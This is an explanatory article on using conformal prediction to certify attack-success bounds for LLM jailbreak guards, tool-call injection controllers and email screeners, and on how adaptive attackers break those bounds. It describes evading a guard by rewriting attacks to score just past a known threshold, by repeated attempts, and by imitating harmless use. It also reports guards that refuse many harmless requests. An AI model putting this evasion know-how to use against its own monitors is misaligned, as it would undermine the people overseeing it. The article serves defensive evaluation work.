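# Conformal Prediction Guarantees Against Attackers Who Adapt

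## What a conformal guarantee promises and what it assumes

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for bounding how often a predictive model errs, and it works for any model and any data distribution. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed it from the late 1990s onward, mainly to put margins of error around forecasts and classifications. More recently, researchers have applied it to attacks on language models. A developer can use a few hundred test attacks to bound the probability that the next attack will succeed. However, the bound assumes that the next attack resembles the test attacks in a precise sense, and this assumption can fail when attackers learn or developers patch their models.

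### From scores to a threshold

Most applications use split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002. It has four steps.

1. Fix a score function, which gives every example a number (in full, the nonconformity score). A high score means that the example fits badly with what the model expects. For a temperature forecast, the distance between the forecast and the actual temperature will do.
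2. Take n held-out examples, the calibration set, and compute the score of each.
3. Choose α, the error rate to permit. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. When a new example arrives, keep every possible answer whose score does not exceed the threshold. These answers form the prediction set.

With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.05, k is 95, so four calibration scores lie above the threshold. The n+1 makes the rule slightly stricter than allowing at most 5% errors on the calibration set. With 100 examples, that simpler rule would allow five errors, while the conformal rule allows four. If k is larger than n, the convention is to set the threshold to infinity, so the prediction set contains every answer.

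### Where the proof uses exchangeability

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage of at least 1−α, where coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) proves this in several ways, all of which rest on the one assumption that the n calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though they are not independent.

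The shortest argument uses ranks. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new example with its true answer. For simplicity, we assume that no two scores are equal.

- The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score. That happens exactly when fewer than k calibration scores lie below Sₙ₊₁, so that it ranks among the k smallest of all n+1 scores.
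- Exchangeability enters here and nowhere else. If the examples are exchangeable, so are their scores, and Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to take each of the n+1 ranks. The chance that it lands among the k smallest is therefore k/(n+1).
- Because k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, k/(n+1) is at least 1−α. It exceeds 1−α by less than 1/(n+1).

Ties can only raise the coverage. The argument does not depend on the quality of the model. A poor model produces large, uninformative prediction sets, but they still contain the truth as often as the guarantee requires.

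The argument does require the score function to be fixed without reference to the calibration set. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues includes an exercise in which an analyst picks whichever of two models does better on the calibration data and loses the guarantee, even though the data are exchangeable. The same thing happens when a developer trains an attack detector on the attacks that will later set its threshold. New attacks then tend to score worse than the ones used in training, so the ranks are no longer uniform, even if no attacker has adapted to the detector.

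### Turning the guarantee into a bound on attacks

A conformal guarantee can bound the success rate of attacks if the calibration examples are attacks. Suppose a guard (a filter placed around a language model) gives every conversation a score that is high when the conversation looks harmless, and blocks every conversation whose score is at or below a threshold. An error is an attack that gets through. With 99 calibration attacks and α = 0.05, the developer sets the threshold at the 95th smallest score. The guard then blocks 95 of the calibration attacks and misses four. It misses a new attack with probability at most 5%, provided that attack is exchangeable with the calibration attacks. So α caps the attack success rate, and coverage is the probability that the guard stops an attack. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) uses this construction for jailbreaks, which are conversations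 that lead a model to produce what it should refuse.

Calibrating on attacks alone gives a much stronger bound than one over all traffic. If attacks make up 2% of conversations, a guard that blocks nothing lets an attack through in at most 2% of conversations, so it meets a 5% bound over all traffic.

Some failures come in degrees, as when an attacker extracts half of a forbidden set of instructions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method from yes-or-no errors to the expected value of a loss. The loss must have an upper limit B, and it must never rise as the system becomes more cautious. Let λ measure caution and let R̂(λ) be the average loss on the n calibration examples. The method picks

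λ̂ = the smallest λ for which n/(n+1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

The left-hand side is the average loss over n+1 examples, assuming the unseen one incurs the worst possible loss. Under exchangeability, the expected loss on the new example at λ̂ is at most α. The proof compares λ̂ with the setting an analyst would choose if the new example's loss were known. At that setting, the new example is equally likely to be any of the n+1, so its expected loss is at most α. Since λ̂ is at least as cautious, the same bound holds there.

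The inventors tested the bound on images of gut polyps, with the share of missed polyp pixels as the loss, α = 0.1 and 1,000 calibration images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the loss averaged 0.0987, just under α, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. The bound depends on the condition that more caution never increases the loss. The inventors construct cases that violate this condition and have an expected loss arbitrarily close to B.

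For attacks that either succeed or fail, B is 1, and the number of calibration attacks limits how low a success rate a developer can certify. Even if the guard stops every calibration attack, so that R̂ is zero, the condition still requires 1/(n+1) ≤ α. A developer needs at least 19 attacks to certify a 5% attack success rate, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer, the method falls back on the most cautious setting available, which for a guard usually means blocking everything.

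### What "distribution-free" leaves open

Statisticians call the bound distribution-free because it holds whatever distribution the attacks come from, but readers can easily take the term to mean more than that.

The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it averages over calibration sets and new examples. A low average can hide a complete failure in one subgroup. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "send this email" with fields for the recipient, body and other details. To change one of those fields, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. On one benchmark, a controller with a 10% limit on violations across all fields kept the overall rate to 2.9% but let through every attacked field of the kind that determines where an action goes. If one kind of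 field makes up a share p of all fields, an overall bound of α permits a violation rate of up to α/p within that kind. These target fields made up about 12% of the total, so even an overall bound of 1% allows roughly 8% of them to go wrong.

The remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. The conformal proof still holds within each group, but the lowest rate it can certify now depends on how many calibration examples that group has. Rahman and colleagues had between 145 and 531 target fields per model for calibration, enough to certify rates of 0.2% to 0.7%. They had at most 22 fields holding credentials, for which the lowest certifiable rate averaged between 6.7% and 63.6% depending on the model, so they had to pool these fields with others. Several fields from the same episode may also be correlated, in which case even these counts overstate the evidence.

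Splitting the population into ever finer groups does not lead to a guarantee for each individual input. In the textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when inputs vary continuously, any method with 1−α coverage at every input under every distribution is no more informative than a rule that ignores the data and returns all possible answers with probability 1−α and none otherwise. A guarantee about one particular attack needs further assumptions.

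The guarantee does not ensure that a guard is useful. Zhang and colleagues point out that a guard that halts every conversation at the start satisfies it. A guard that blocks 95% of conversations at random also satisfies it if α is 5%. A bound on attack success is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of harmless conversations the guard blocks. Calibrating on attacks does not control that share, which depends on how well the score separates attacks from ordinary use.

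### One calibration set, and how far it can stray

The conformal guarantee is an average over calibration sets, but a developer has only one. If the examples are independent draws and the scores are continuous, the coverage that a particular calibration set gives on future examples follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution. This is because the fraction of the population that scores below each calibration example is uniform between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the k-th smallest of these n fractions.

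For n = 99 and α = 0.05, this distribution is Beta(95, 5). Its mean is 0.95, as the guarantee requires, and its variance is α(1−α)/(n+2), which gives a standard deviation of about 0.022. About 44% of calibration sets of this size leave the guard with a true attack success rate above the nominal 5% cap, and about one in forty leaves it above 10%. The marginal guarantee still holds because it averages over all calibration sets, including those that give rates below 5%. The standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

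A developer who wants confidence in their particular calibration set can use a stricter threshold. With the same 99 attacks, moving the threshold from the 95th to the 98th smallest score means the guard misses one calibration attack instead of four, and lowers the chance of a true miss rate above 5% to about 4%. This requires independent draws. Exchangeability is not enough, because the calibration scores might then all shift together and be a poor guide to the population.

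The stricter version resembles the ordinary way of reporting a test. An analyst runs a fixed system against n attacks, counts the successes, and computes a binomial upper confidence bound on the true rate. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that no successes in 520 attempts gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57%, using the standard exact method, the Clopper–Pearson bound. The conformal floor for 520 attacks is 1/521, or 0.19%. This is a third of the confidence bound because the conformal guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over calibration sets, while the confidence bound falls below the true rate in at most 5% of repeated tests. A 1% rate requires at least 99 attacks for the conformal guarantee and 299 for the confidence bound.

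The confidence bound measures a system as it stands, while split conformal prediction chooses a threshold to meet a target. An analyst can also use testing to choose a setting, as long as they correct for the number of candidates. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) does this for a guard that is a language model and has no score to threshold. The method generates candidate instructions for the guard, tests each one's missed-attack rate against α with a correction for multiple tests, and keeps the certified candidate that lets the most harmless queries pass.

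### What a measured attack success rate refers to

Both kinds of bound concern a rate in some population of attacks, and reports often leave that population vague. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that a measured attack success rate estimates a population quantity, which has no definite meaning until someone states a threat model. In the paper, a threat model consists of a criterion for success, a distribution over the attacker's goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works, such as resources and access. Changing any of these changes the quantity being estimated.

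The main example is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% figure used the best of 392 sampled responses for each goal, while the 31% figure used a single response. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per response succeeds at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the comparison cannot show that the first method is better.

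How success is judged matters as much. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and tried them on three models. The measured success rate was 96.0% when any response without refusal phrases counted as a success, and 2.7% when a language model assessed whether the response was specific and convincing. For one model, 31 of the 50 final responses that a separate scorer selected only translated the request back into English.

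A conformal bound caps the rate of the event the judge records, so these problems affect it too. If a judge notices only 80% of real successes and never raises a false alarm, a certified rate of 5% allows a true rate of up to 6.25%. Unlike sampling error, this gap does not shrink as the calibration set grows.

Kaur adds that a test can miss rare failures. A system that produces harmful output once in 1,000 attempts has a 59.4% chance of passing a 520-prompt test without a failure. Reducing that chance below 5% takes about 2,995 prompts, compared with 299 for a failure rate of one in 100. Kaur still considers such tests useful for failures as common as 1%, where a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than one observed failure. But the calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, and many test sets consist of variations on a few templates. With 25 variations per template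 and a modest correlation of 0.1 among them, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

A test on clean inputs bounds the failure rate only for the distribution it sampled. However large the test, failures might be concentrated on inputs that it almost never includes and that attackers use almost exclusively. Conformal prediction relies on the assumption of exchangeability to extend results from test data to the inputs seen in use.

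### Four ways to adapt

Whether adaptation breaks exchangeability depends on what the attacker adapts to. Rahman and colleagues use the word "certificate" only where exchangeability holds or after a fresh calibration, and report everything else as measured compliance. This distinction matters because a guard can still meet its target in tests when the proof no longer applies.

An attacker may adapt within one conversation, rephrasing after each refusal. The proof still holds if the calibration examples are whole conversations. Zhang and colleagues give the example of drawing an attacker at random from a finite pool and letting her attack as well as she can for one conversation. Conversations drawn this way remain exchangeable even though the turns within each one depend on one another. However, the sample is smaller because each conversation counts as only one example, just as Kaur notes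 of testing in general that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each informed by the last, has run one trial.

Adaptation across attempts is harder to handle. A blocked attacker can open a new conversation and use what the first one revealed. Unless the calibration attackers had the same history of failures, the new attempt's score is no longer equally likely to take each rank among the calibration scores. Also, α limits only the probability that a single attempt succeeds, so an attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed at least once, even without learning anything.

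An attacker may also adapt to the published threshold. The developer computes the threshold from the calibration attacks, so none of the calibration attackers can have aimed at it. Someone who knows the score function and the threshold can rewrite an attack until its score is just above the threshold. That attack's rank is at least k+1 by construction, and coverage for this attacker may be zero.

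Finally, after a developer patches a model, an attacker may switch to whatever attacks still work. The threshold still in use is then stale, because it was computed for the earlier version. Rescoring the old attacks on the new version is not enough if the developer used them to build the patch, since the patched model will handle them better than it handles new ones. To compute a valid threshold, the developer would need attacks that were not used to build the patch and that resemble what attackers try against the new version.

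## Guards that carry a conformal bound on attack success

Several guards published in 2026 come with a conformal guarantee. They treat different examples as exchangeable, and that choice determines which attackers the guarantee covers. Conf-Guard calibrates on whole attack conversations, while a controller for tool calls calibrates on individual fields. Other guards calibrate on harmless messages, which bounds false alarms but not attack success.

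### How Conf-Guard decides when to stop

Conf-Guard follows a conversation turn by turn, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. After each turn, a score function s rates the conversation so far, and a low score means that it looks like a jailbreak. When the score first falls to a threshold λ or below, the guard withholds that reply and ends the conversation. For a conversation z, the last reply the user sees is therefore number

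τ(z, λ) = (the first turn t at which s(z₁, …, z_t) ≤ λ) − 1,

or the final reply if the score never falls that far. The −1 is there because the guard reads a reply before deciding whether to show it. Zhang and colleagues also describe a version that decides from the user's message and the earlier turns, which saves the cost of generating a reply that nobody will see.

To calibrate the guard, a developer needs n attack conversations, each with a label τ* marking the last reply that was safe to show. The guard stops conversation i in time if τ(zᵢ, λ) ≤ τ*ᵢ. The threshold is

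λ̂ = the smallest λ for which (1/n) · #{i : τ(zᵢ, λ) ≤ τ*ᵢ} ≥ (n+1)(1−α)/n,

where # counts the conversations that meet the condition. Theorem 1 of the paper assumes that the n labelled conversations and the new one are exchangeable, and that the developer chose s independently of them. Then

P(τ(Zₙ₊₁, λ̂) ≤ τ*ₙ₊₁) ≥ 1−α.

So the probability that an attack gets a harmful reply in front of the user is at most α.

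Zhang and colleagues prove this as a case of conformal risk control, using the fact that raising λ can only make the guard stop earlier. A more direct proof reduces each attack conversation to one number, the lowest score it reaches up to and including the first harmful reply. A threshold stops the attack in time exactly when it is at least that number, so λ̂ is the k-th smallest of the n numbers, with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, and the usual rank argument applies. An attack that never draws out a harmful reply counts as stopped at any threshold, so the bound covers the guard and the model behind it as a pair.

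The bound still holds when an attacker adapts within a conversation, because the proof reduces each conversation to one number, its lowest score. The developer can also record the calibration conversations with no guard running, because an attacker who does not know about the guard has the same conversation with or without it until it intervenes.

An attacker who has studied the deployed guard might keep her wording bland, or spread a request over several replies that each score well. The calibration attackers had no reason to do this, so her lowest score would then come from a different distribution than theirs. The score function is fixed before calibration, so the developer can show it to the red team (people hired to attack the system) and obtain a bound for attackers who know it. Attackers who also know the threshold are harder to account for. A second red team could attack the finished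 guard, but calibrating on those attacks would produce a new threshold that the second team never faced.

To stop fewer harmless conversations, Zhang and colleagues combine a jailbreak classifier with a measure of how far a turn lies from known harmless turns. The guard can add the two scores or give each its own threshold. If it stops as soon as either score crosses its threshold, calibrating each at α is enough, because an extra reason to stop cannot let more attacks through. If it stops only once both have crossed, each must be calibrated at the stricter level α/2, which raises the minimum number of calibration attacks from 19 to 39 at α = 5%.

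### What the 78 configurations test

In most of the attacks tested, one language model, the Attacker, pursues a harmful goal against another, the Responder. The Attacker follows one of 13 published multi-turn strategies on one of ten topics. Another set of attacks uses prompts written by human red-teamers, to which the Responder replies. Zhang and colleagues ran two pairs of models and the human set, each with a normal Responder and with one instructed to comply on the final turn, which produced six datasets. On each dataset they tested six classifiers that judge replies and seven that judge prompts. Across these 78 configurations, they found no violation of the bound beyond small dips that sampling noise can explain.

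This confirms that the method works as the theorem predicts, but it is weak evidence about real attackers. In every configuration, the calibration and test conversations come from the same dataset, so exchangeability holds more or less by construction. The 78 configurations also reuse the same conversations, so they amount to far fewer than 78 independent tests. Finally, the Attacker never interacts with the guards, because it responds to the Responder and the researchers apply the guards to the finished transcripts.

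The bound also depends on the Responder's labels, which mark its own replies as harmful or not. Three annotators checked a tenth of the jailbreak conversations in three of the datasets. They agreed with the Responder's labels 95.5% of the time, and all three agreed with one another on 90.4% of turns.

The full calibration sets for the model-generated attacks contain 416 conversations. Zhang and colleagues also tried sets of 15, 30, 45 and 60, and the bound held at each size. With 15 conversations, however, the guard can meet a target below 6.25% only by ending every conversation before the first reply. The true attack success rate also varies more with small sets. For a 10% target, its standard deviation under the Beta distribution described earlier is 3.8 percentage points with 60 conversations and 1.5 with 416.

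In practice, a low bound can require a guard to refuse many harmless conversations. Zhang and colleagues compared versions of the guard with each set to refuse 5% of harmless conversations. With the compliant Responder, the version they selected let through 3.4% of the attacks between GPT models and 47.2% of the human-written attacks. The corresponding values of α were 3% and 55.5%. Even with 15% of harmless conversations refused, the guard let through 19.1% of the human-written attacks. A developer could obtain a valid 5% bound for those attacks, but only with a guard that refuses more than 15% of harmless conversations.

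### Attack strategies missing from the calibration set

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues deliberately broke exchangeability by calibrating the guard on ten of the 13 strategies and testing it only on the other three, ActorAttack, Crescendo and Foot in the Door. They used one dataset, in which Gemini models play both roles and the Responder complies. The bound held in most cases but failed in others, including with Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier that reads only prompts. The paper presents the results as curves and does not state how far the success rate exceeded its cap. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the guard can be quite robust to a change in attacks.

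The experiment supports only a modest version of that conclusion. If the strategies are equally common, about 48 of the 208 test attacks use one of the three held-out strategies. A measured success rate near 10% would have a standard error of about four percentage points, so a moderate violation could easily go unnoticed. The held-out attacks are also not very new, because the same Attacker model wrote them from the same instructions, with only the name and description of the technique changed, and the calibration set still contained other multi-turn techniques such as Chain of Attack. None of the strategies was designed to defeat Conf-Guard. An attacker who searches for its weaknesses would probably do better, and Zhang and colleagues list newly developed jailbreaks as a main limitation.

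### A separate risk budget for each kind of field

Rahman and colleagues' controller for tool calls uses a smaller unit. The previous section showed that an overall budget can hide violations in target fields, and Rahman and colleagues prove that a controller calibrated only on average losses cannot avoid this. They construct two situations, one where every violation changes the body of a message and one where every violation changes where the message goes. The scores and average loss are the same in both, so such a controller must behave the same way in both. To guarantee a violation rate of at most 1% in target fields, which make up about 12% of the total, it has to hold the overall rate to 0.12%, even when nobody is attacking the target fields.

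Four ways of averaging or weighting the loss were tested with a single threshold and a 1% budget for target-field violations. Depending on the model and the weighting, target-field violations reached 21.2% or task completion fell as low as 0.4%.

Their own method sets a threshold for each role, meaning each kind of field. The score compares a field's value with the untrusted text the agent has read and with the user's request. It is high when the value resembles the untrusted text more. The controller allows a field if its score is at or below the threshold for its role. For role r, with n_r calibration fields and a budget α(r), that threshold is the largest one for which

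(1 + number of violated calibration fields it would allow) / (n_r + 1) ≤ α(r).

This is conformal risk control with a yes-or-no loss. It requires a new field to be exchangeable with calibration fields of the same role. Rahman and colleagues also give a stricter version that meets the budgets of all groups at once with a chosen probability, if the fields within each group are independent.

The certified rate equals the share of fields that attackers target multiplied by the attack success rate on those fields, because the calibration fields include clean ones. In the benchmarks, 85% to 94% of target fields were under attack, so the certified rate and the attack success rate were nearly equal. As with any bound over all traffic, the budget is much easier to meet when attacks are rare, so Rahman and colleagues also describe a variant calibrated only on attacked fields. Both versions cover only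 field values, so an attacker could still influence which tool the agent uses or make it skip an action.

### An attacker who picks the least detectable injection

Rahman and colleagues also test a limited form of adaptation, in which the attacker has several successful injections from attack families absent from calibration and uses the one that is hardest to detect. The violation budget for target fields was 2%. A single fixed threshold, modelled on an earlier defence called PACT, allowed violations in 3.6% to 6.5% of target fields, while the controller with separate thresholds allowed 0.0%.

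This result counts only as measured compliance under the paper's own rule for using the word "certificate", because the attack families were new. The attacker is also weaker than "adaptive" might suggest. The evaluation replays recorded agent runs, and the attacker selects from existing injections without searching for one that defeats this controller. Rahman and colleagues exclude gradient-based attacks, a common way to search for such an injection by optimising a prompt's wording using a model's internal gradients.

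The 0.0% is partly due to how much the role-based controller blocks. In the main comparison across six models, it altered or blocked 30.6% of harmless fields, compared with 6.6% for the PACT-style threshold. When the system rejected every flagged call, agents completed 9.9% of their tasks under the controller and 27.2% under the PACT-style threshold. With no defence, they completed 35.1%.

This robustness seems to come mostly from treating the roles separately, with little contribution from the conformal calculation. In tests on eight combinations of new attacks and models, separate thresholds for each role stayed within budget every time, whether they were fixed or conformal. A conformal method with a single threshold for all roles stayed within budget only 57.5% of the time.

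The score works largely by spotting values copied word for word from untrusted text, so a harder test uses attacks that avoid leaving the value there in plain form. The probability that the score ranks a violated target field above a clean one then falls from 0.76 to 0.39, which is worse than chance. The researchers left the PACT-style threshold unchanged, and it allowed 4.8% violations on average and 60% in the worst case. They recalibrated the role-based controller on the new attacks, and it allowed only 0.04% but altered or blocked 84% of harmless fields. The comparison favours the controller, since only the controller was recalibrated. The result does show that calibration can preserve a bound after the score has stopped working, but the resulting system is close to unusable.

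### Guards calibrated on harmless traffic

Attacks are scarce and ordinary messages are plentiful, so some developers calibrate on ordinary messages alone. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, do this for email screening. They take 2,000 legitimate emails and a fixed scoring model that gives suspicious emails high scores. For a new email x, they compute

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration emails that score at least as high as x) / 2,001.

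If email x is legitimate and exchangeable with the calibration emails, the chance that p(x) is α or lower is at most α. The system can therefore limit the false-alarm rate of each action. Bista and colleagues' system sends an email to an analyst when p(x) is 10% or lower, sends it to a specialist at 1% or lower, and blocks it automatically at 0.5% or lower.

If a company receives 50,000 emails a day and 1% of them are phishing, a guard with a 1% false-alarm rate sends about 500 legitimate emails to the company's analysts every day. Even if the guard catches every phishing email, about half of the emails the analysts review are false alarms.

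New attacks do not affect this guarantee, because the proof involves only legitimate emails. However phishing changes, a legitimate email is still equally likely to take any rank among other legitimate emails. An attacker could break the bound only by adding messages to the calibration set or changing what legitimate emails look like. Legitimate emails can also change without any attacker. When Bista and colleagues calibrated a BERT classifier (an older, smaller kind of language model) on legitimate emails from one public collection and tested it on those from another, the false-alarm rate was 2.1% against a target of 1%.

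The guarantee does not cover how many attacks the guard catches. On the same test emails and with the same 1% limit on false alarms, the guard caught 99.5% of malicious emails when BERT supplied the scores, 87.5% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 56.4% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o used only ten distinct scores, so moving the threshold by one step let many more malicious emails through. Averaging three GPT-4o runs gave finer scores and raised the share caught to 73.2%. With Claude and a 0.1% limit, the guard still kept false alarms within the limit but caught only 4.0% of malicious emails.

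These figures come from old public email collections, whose senders didn't know about the models scoring them. Under the 1% limit, legitimate emails trigger the guard at most 1% of the time. Emails from a sender who learned to make them score like legitimate ones would trigger it no more often.

In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi applies a similar idea to jailbreak classifiers. The exchangeable examples are a harmless prompt and its paraphrases. If rewording makes no real difference, the prompt's score should be equally likely to rank anywhere among its paraphrases' scores. Punjabi tested five classifiers from five vendors on 150 harmless prompts from two collections designed to provoke false refusals. At their default settings, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of harmless paraphrases.

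Punjabi then calibrated a threshold for each prompt, which brought false alarm rates to 11–23%. On JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, detection rates fell from 36–100% to 10–42%. Four of the five classifiers caught 10–14% of the harmful requests, roughly the rate at which they flagged harmless prompts. This suggests that much of their original detection came from rejecting anything on a sensitive topic. The harmless prompts were unusually difficult, though, so the classifiers would probably do better at separating attacks from ordinary traffic.

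A false-alarm bound can also help a developer notice that attacks have changed. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, monitor a stream of attack prompts and test whether any known attack method could have produced it. Their detector, Persist-3, uses the target model's internal representation of each prompt to compute a conformal p-value against each known method. It averages the evidence against each method over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm if even the best-fitting method fits badly three times in a row.

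Qian and colleagues bound the probability of an alarm when the attacks come from a known method, but detection of unseen sources is less reliable. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of them, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%. Adding either detector to an existing guard intercepted 7 to 10 percentage points more of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The analysis assumes that prompts are independent draws from one source until the attacker switches to another, which is not true of an attacker who changes approach after every failure. Persist-3 also needs 12 prompts after a switch before the old source stops influencing it. If the detector raises no alarm, a developer therefore has only weak grounds for thinking that a bound on attack success still applies.

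### How much a guard has to refuse

Every guard described here can lower its error rate by refusing more, and there is a limit to how little refusal can suffice. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives it for language models that perform tasks such as extracting names from text and that may withhold an answer. Let μ be the error rate if the system releases everything, and α the highest error rate permitted among released answers. Suppose μ is above α and the system releases a share p of its answers. Errors among released answers make up at most αp of the total. Errors among withheld answers make up at most 1−p, which would mean that every withheld answer was wrong. So μ ≤ αp + (1−p), and rearranging gives

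share withheld = 1−p ≥ (μ−α)/(1−α).

To reach a 10% error target, a model with a 24% error rate must withhold at least 15.6% of its answers, and a model with a 42% error rate must withhold at least 35.6%. These minimums don't depend on the score or the calibration method, so neither a tighter bound nor more calibration data can lower them.

A system can withhold the minimum only if every answer it withholds is completely wrong, which requires a score that identifies errors very well. Kotte attributes part of any withholding beyond the minimum to how badly the score ranks answers by risk. If the score carries no information, the system is in effect withholding answers at random. The error rate among the rest then stays at μ, and the system can meet the target only by withholding everything.

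Conf-Guard's target is slightly different because its success rate counts stopped attacks in the denominator. By the same reasoning, the guard must stop at least a share μ−α of attacks, where μ is the share that would succeed without a guard and α is the target success rate. If μ is 60% and α is 5%, the guard must stop at least 55% of attacks. It can do this without affecting harmless users if the score perfectly separates attacks from ordinary conversations.

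An attacker can make attacks harder to separate from harmless conversations by imitating ordinary use. Suppose every attack would succeed without the guard, and attack conversations now have the same distribution of scores as harmless ones. A developer who recalibrates on the new attacks can still obtain a 5% bound on attack success, but the threshold that stops 95% of attacks will also stop about 95% of harmless conversations.

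## How an attacker who learns from earlier attempts breaks the bound

Recalibrating takes time because the developer first has to collect the new attacks. Meanwhile, the old threshold stays in use, and an attacker can exploit it by trying more often and learning which attempts work.

### Repeated attempts without learning

A bound of α = 5% permits each attempt a 5% chance of success. If an attacker makes 20 independent attempts at that rate, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

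The attempts are not quite independent, because they all face the same threshold, which may happen to be lax or strict. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derives the exact probabilities. Take 99 calibration attacks with the threshold at the 95th smallest score, and suppose the guard has stopped the first m attempts. There are now 99 + m earlier scores, of which 95 + m lie at or below the threshold. If all the attacks are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the next score is equally likely to take each of 100 + m ranks, and the guard stops the attempt if it takes one of the lowest 95 + m. The chance of stopping it is therefore (95 + m)/(100 + m). Multiplying these chances for m = 0 to 19, most factors cancel, which leaves

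P(all 20 stopped) = (95·96·97·98·99)/(115·116·117·118·119) ≈ 0.392.

So at least one attempt succeeds with probability about 61%. This is slightly below 64% because each stopped attempt is evidence of a stricter threshold.

The calculation assumes that the 20 attempts are exchangeable with the calibration attacks and with one another, as they would be if each were a fresh draw from the same pool. An attacker who pursues one goal in one style makes attempts that resemble each other more than they resemble the calibration attacks. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the dependence between attempts is unknown, the chance that at least one succeeds could be anywhere from 5%, if they all succeed or fail together, to 100%, if no two can both succeed.

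Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model a case in between. Each harmful request has its own chance of success per attempt, and these chances follow a Beta distribution with parameters a and b. Averaging over requests gives

share of requests that succeed within N attempts = 1 − Γ(a+b)·Γ(b+N) / (Γ(b)·Γ(a+b+N)),

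where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large N, the share that still fails shrinks in proportion to N^(−a). Setting a = 5 and b = 95 gives the 61% above, because the miss rate of a guard with 99 calibration attacks follows that Beta distribution. If requests differ much more from one another, say with a = 0.5 and b = 9.5, the average chance per attempt is still 5%. Twenty attempts then succeed on about 44% of requests and 1,000 attempts on about 90%.

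Which of two attacks succeeds more often can therefore depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes random changes to the text succeeded less often than a method called ADV-LLM on the first attempt, but more often within 15 attempts. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts. Their average error was under two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler baseline. Their model treats the attempts on one request as independent, so it doesn't account for an attacker who learns from earlier ones.

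A developer can also certify a whole series of attempts. If the threshold is the highest of n calibration scores, the guard stops all N attempts exactly when the highest of the n + N scores belongs to a calibration attack, which happens with probability n/(n+N). Keeping the chance of any success in 20 attempts to 5% therefore requires 380 calibration attacks, compared with 19 for a single attempt.

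### How much a change in the attacks can cost

An attacker who learns will send attacks that differ from those in the calibration set. The total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, limits the damage. For any given threshold, "the score lies above the threshold" is one such event, so its probability cannot rise by more than the total variation distance when new attacks replace the old ones. Averaging over calibration sets gives

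attack success rate ≤ α + total variation distance between calibration attacks and new attacks.

Correia and Louizos (2025) give a similar short proof in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, had earlier derived a more general version that allows each calibration example to come from a different distribution. An attacker who has studied the deployed guard may send different attacks depending on its threshold. The distance must then be averaged over thresholds too.

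The loss can come close to this limit. Suppose a fifth of the new attacks use a trick that no calibration attack used and that always gets past the guard, while the rest are unchanged. The distance is 0.2, and the attack success rate rises from 5% to 0.8 × 5% + 20% = 24%, one percentage point below the limit. If every new attack uses the trick, the distance is 1 and the guarantee no longer limits the success rate.

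More often the limit is too pessimistic, because it counts every change in the attacks, even those that don't affect the scores. If a guard scores French and English alike, an attacker who translates every prompt into French could raise the distance to 1 without changing the success rate. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives bounds based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares only the scores. It is the largest gap, across all possible scores, between the shares of the two distributions at or below a given score. In one example in the paper, the total variation bound is too loose to guarantee any coverage, while the new bound still supports 90% coverage as the sample grows. Estimating either distance requires a sample of the new attacks, which the developer has only after the attacker sends them.

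Only movement across the threshold changes coverage. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, write the loss as an exact identity. Pair each example's old score s₀ with its new score s₁, and let λ be the threshold. Then

loss of coverage = P(s₀ ≤ λ < s₁) − P(s₁ ≤ λ < s₀).

For a guard, the first term is the share of attacks that it used to stop and now misses, and the second is the share that it used to miss and now stops. All other attacks cancel out. An attacker gains nothing by rewriting an attack so that its score rises from far below the threshold to just below it, or by improving an attack that already worked.

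### Keeping the attack that works

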